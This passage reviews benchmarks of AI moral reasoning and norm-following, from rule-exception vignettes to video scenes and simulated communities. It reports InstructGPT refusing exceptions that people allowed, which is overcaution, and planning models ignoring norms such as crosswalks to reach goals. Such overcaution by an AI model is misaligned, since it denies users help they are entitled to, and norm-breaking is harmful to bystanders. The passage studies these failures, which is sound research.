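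If a model intervenes in half of its runs under every wording, it is in effect choosing at random and fails on decisiveness. If it intervenes in half of its runs overall because it always does so under some wordings and never under others, it fails on stability. A model that intervened every time would meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth, because some versions remove the need to intervene.

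None of the nine models met the conditions in all three jobs, and success in one job did not predict success in another. Rewording alone changed how often a model made one choice by up to 99 percentage points. Each wording had 100 runs, so sampling noise does not explain this shift. But it is the largest of 135 such comparisons (nine models, three jobs, five levels of severity), so it does not show how common large shifts are.

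The test has no human baseline, and people's judgments are not perfectly stable either. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, cite experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They put short irrelevant passages, such as a description of a bad smell, in front of moral questions for language models. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases. Much of this drop came from adding any passage at all, since no model's probability fell by much more than 10% relative to a neutral passage. GPT-4.1, the only large model they tested, was steadier. The passages did not significantly change its verdicts on other people's conduct, though unpleasant ones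 still made it less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases.

### Judging written cases

The older tests consist of short written cases. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) has 148 cases about when it is acceptable to break a rule. The rules are not to jump a queue, not to interfere with other people's property, and not to "cannonball" into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers invented the last rule and the reasons for it, such as that the splashes would ruin children's paintings. The cases vary in whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose, and in who gains and who loses. Models' answers are judged against the majority opinion of a group of US residents. For example, 88% thought that a diabetic who urgently needs sugar may go to the front of the queue in a deli, and 5% thought the same of a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

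InstructGPT, a leading model at the time, allowed almost no exceptions. In 98.5% of its errors, it forbade something that people allowed. When Jin and colleagues asked it to explain its answers, it quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances 79% of the time. Asking it first about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose raised its F1 score, which balances the two kinds of answer, from 54 to 64. Guessing scores about 49. But its accuracy was then 66%, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "no". These results are from 2022, and the models are now several generations old. The test's design has lasted better, because it varies one rule in dozens of ways and so tests for exceptions directly.

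Whoever writes a vignette like these solves the frame problem for the machine by keeping the details that matter, leaving out the rest, and using words like "steal" that make clear what is at stake. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this helps. They gave twelve published vignettes to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and to members of the public. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, with no official solution to consult, and judged, among other things, which answer better identified the morally relevant features. A second experiment used twelve new scenarios with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language.

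With the published vignettes, none of the six models did worse than the human answers on any question, and four were better at identifying relevant features. With the new scenarios, none was better at identifying relevant features, and three were worse. Based on these results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53% of comparisons with the human answer on the published vignettes and 41% on the new scenarios.

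The reversal is real but modest, and GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 still did as well as people. Hidden relevance may not be the only cause. The new scenarios also could not have been in the models' training data, and most raters in the second experiment were British, whereas most in the first were North American. The human baseline was demanding in one respect, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each case. In the second experiment they added answers from professional philosophers, which raters scored no higher than the public's. Philosophical training may not help with such cases, or lay raters may not notice when it does.

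A right verdict can also come from bad reasoning, so some researchers grade the reasoning. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion names one thing that good reasoning about the case would include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. A separate language model then checks the reasoning that the tested model wrote before answering against each criterion.

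The 14 models in the main results, all from 2025, met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The 48% comes from the paper's table of results, while its text gives 41.5%. For closed models such as GPT-5, the grader usually had only a summary of the reasoning. Longer reasoning also had more chances to meet a criterion, and in several families the smaller models wrote more and scored higher than the large ones.

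These scores are better than they look. To check the criteria, the researchers had experts write analyses of 30 dilemmas, at about 500 words each. The best of these averaged 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1, so a model that scores little more than half has not failed at moral reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the models did badly because they had a different task from the experts. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria instead of an analysis, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, whereas the same models' open-ended answers met 68% to 72%. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

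The original scores understated what the models knew, but the new measure overstates it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The measure therefore probably tests for common moral knowledge, which even small models have. It does not test whether a model can tell which of the listed points should decide the case.

### Reading a scene and acting in it

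A robot has to judge a situation from what it sees rather than from a written vignette. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 1,077 video clips that people filmed from their own point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping oneself safe. In each of the 1,853 questions, the system has to choose the most appropriate next action from five options, and then the best reason for it.

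The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both parts right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70% of the errors were failures of normative reasoning, in which the models misjudged which actions were acceptable or which norm took priority. Fewer than a quarter came from misperceiving the video.

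The gap between models and people comes partly from how the researchers built the test. They kept only answers that human validators agreed on or that the researchers settled themselves, which raises the human score. They removed questions that a model could answer without the video, which lowers the models' scores. The models also received only one frame per second and no sound. All of the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so 53.7% is not a reliable estimate of what current models would score.

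Asking a system to choose from a list still reveals that the question is about appropriate behaviour. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes this hint. Each of its 550 simulated scenes includes an everyday goal, such as reaching a place across a road, and a picture of what the robot would see. The model writes a plan as a sequence of actions. It can reach every goal with a plan that follows the relevant norm or one that breaks it, for instance by using the crosswalk or ignoring it. Each scene has one version with no cue about the norm, one that names a broad category such as "traffic rules", and one that states the specific rule.

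Without a cue, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4% of runs but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A cue giving the broad category raised compliance to 43.9%, and one giving the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. No plan complied without a cue in tasks about returning shared objects or washing used dishes. With the specific rule, 50% complied in the shared-object tasks and 43% in the dishwashing tasks. These models had very likely learned that people wash up after themselves, so the test isolates the gap between knowing a norm and acting on it.

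NormAct has no reported human baseline. Zhao and colleagues checked that each scene has a plan that satisfies both the goal and the norm, but not how often people would choose such a plan. This matters for the dishes example, because someone asked to do one small errand in a simulated kitchen might not think it includes washing up. The scenes are also synthetic, and the models did not have to carry out their plans.

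### Learning a norm that nobody has stated

A model may have read about crosswalks thousands of times, but it cannot have read about the customs of a particular care home, which new staff learn by watching people and being corrected. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn norms this way, using 50 norms made arbitrary so that a model could not already know them. The norms cover, for example, which door to leave by, which way to walk round a room, and the shape of a queue.

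The model plays a newcomer in a simulated community of six to ten agents, in a setting such as a café or a clothing store. It can break the norm, but whenever any agent does so, a red cross visible to everyone appears on that agent. After 200 steps, the newcomer's written belief about the norm is fixed. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks with that belief, in the same layout and in one it has not seen. A run counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes its task without violating the norm.

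| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best attempt at each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 completed its task in 95.7% of runs on the familiar layout, so the tasks themselves were easy for it. GPT-5.6 Sol also did well when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what the norm was.

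The 88% human success rate counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed 88% of the time. Li and colleagues included people mainly to check that the tasks were solvable, and this result does not establish that an average person beats Opus 5.

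The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it must stay more than six squares away from agents of another group. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it received a red cross for its own next mistake. People reported learning either mainly from watching others or equally from watching others and their own experience.

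The experiment's design may partly explain this. The model's context held only the last ten steps and a lasting record of violations, so it lost any earlier evidence of compliance that it had not incorporated into its belief. A person who recorded only punishments would also learn little from good behaviour. The simulated community is simpler than a real one in other ways, since sanctions are immediate and reliable and there is only one norm to learn.

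### What an explicit store of norms adds

NormAct and *EGONORMIA* both include experiments that give a model norms from outside. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help with the same 550 scenes.

| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the goal and picture | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a store of 150,000 entries | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
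| The broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A cue from a small model trained to find relevant norms | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A written description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The large store raised compliance by three points and the specific rule by 49. A description of the scene that mentioned no norm did almost as well as the rule. Evidently, Gemini 3 Pro already had the norms and mostly failed to detect that one applied.

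The apparent conflict with the finding by Rezaei and colleagues that perception was rarely the problem may come from how the descriptions were written. The people who wrote them selected the facts relevant to the norm, such as who owned an object, and left out the rest of the room. A model can recognise every object in a picture and still need help picking out the relevant facts.

The retrieval method may explain the poor result for the large store. Zhao and colleagues did not check independently whether the five norms it found were relevant to the scene, and they tried it with only one model. Rezaei and colleagues got better results from retrieval by storing cases instead of general norms. Their system describes the new scene, finds the five most similar situations in the *EGONORMIA* collection, and shows them to the model as examples. On unseen questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8%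 to 49.2%. Five cases picked at random raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the improvement came from choosing similar cases. On videos from a robot's point of view, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 1 to 5 out of 11, while people got 8. That is encouraging, but 11 questions are too few to establish much.

Both experiments support the idea behind the norm network of Malle and colleagues, that a store of norms is useful only if the situation calls up the right few entries. A list tells a current model nothing new about a widely known norm, such as waiting in a queue, and helping the model notice the queue is more useful. Written norms help a great deal with local customs, and in NormGym they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 44.0% to 90.7%.

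Models can break a norm even when they are given the right rule. Gemini 3 Pro did so in almost 30% of scenes after Zhao and colleagues had stated the rule. Across all three models in NormAct, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of runs when the rule was given, but failures in which the model sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A system that stores norms therefore also needs a way to make its plans follow them, such as a check on each action before the robot takes it.

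### Whether right answers show competence

A system that passed all of these tests might still lack moral competence. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. The work has a practical motive, because someone who wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant needs to know how it will behave in untested cases. The organ example comes from an account by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works.

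Haas and colleagues raise three difficulties. The first is the "facsimile problem", which Libert and colleagues summarise as the worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments beneath it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second, that moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, including non-moral ones. A right answer is therefore weak evidence about which considerations produced it. The third is moral pluralism. A model used all over the world faces communities that disagree about morality, but the annotators for *EGONORMIA* and the participants in Jin and colleagues' study were all from the United States.

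Kilov and colleagues illustrate the first worry with a hypothetical system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their common mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The same objection applies to Delphi's agreement with its labellers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise criticize existing tests for mostly checking whether models match human judgments.

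No finite set of right answers could settle whether a model follows a norm, since Wittgenstein's pupil also gave right answers up to 1000 before going wrong. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test, such as the paraphrases of Libert and colleagues, is designed to make a model fail where it had previously done well. The more changes in wording and irrelevant detail a judgment survives, the less plausible it is that the judgment depended on the wording.

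Testing models on new norms is another way to rule out imitation. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and made all the other agents also do something unrelated that nobody enforced. A model that only copied the other agents would have mistaken this habit for the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and it still followed six of the eight norms perfectly. This is modest evidence that it can distinguish what a community demands from what its members happen to do, which Malle and colleagues had doubted that a system that learns from behaviour could do.

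Researchers can also look for the considerations inside the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses its 73 pairs about lying and similar acts to locate the parts of a network that respond to a moral difference. To check whether these parts respond specifically to morality, it adds pairs about etiquette, prudence and taste, and control sentences such as "The weather in Paris during summer is typically". If a part responds as strongly to the weather sentence as to a lie that saves lives, its response is not evidence that moral considerations produced the answer.
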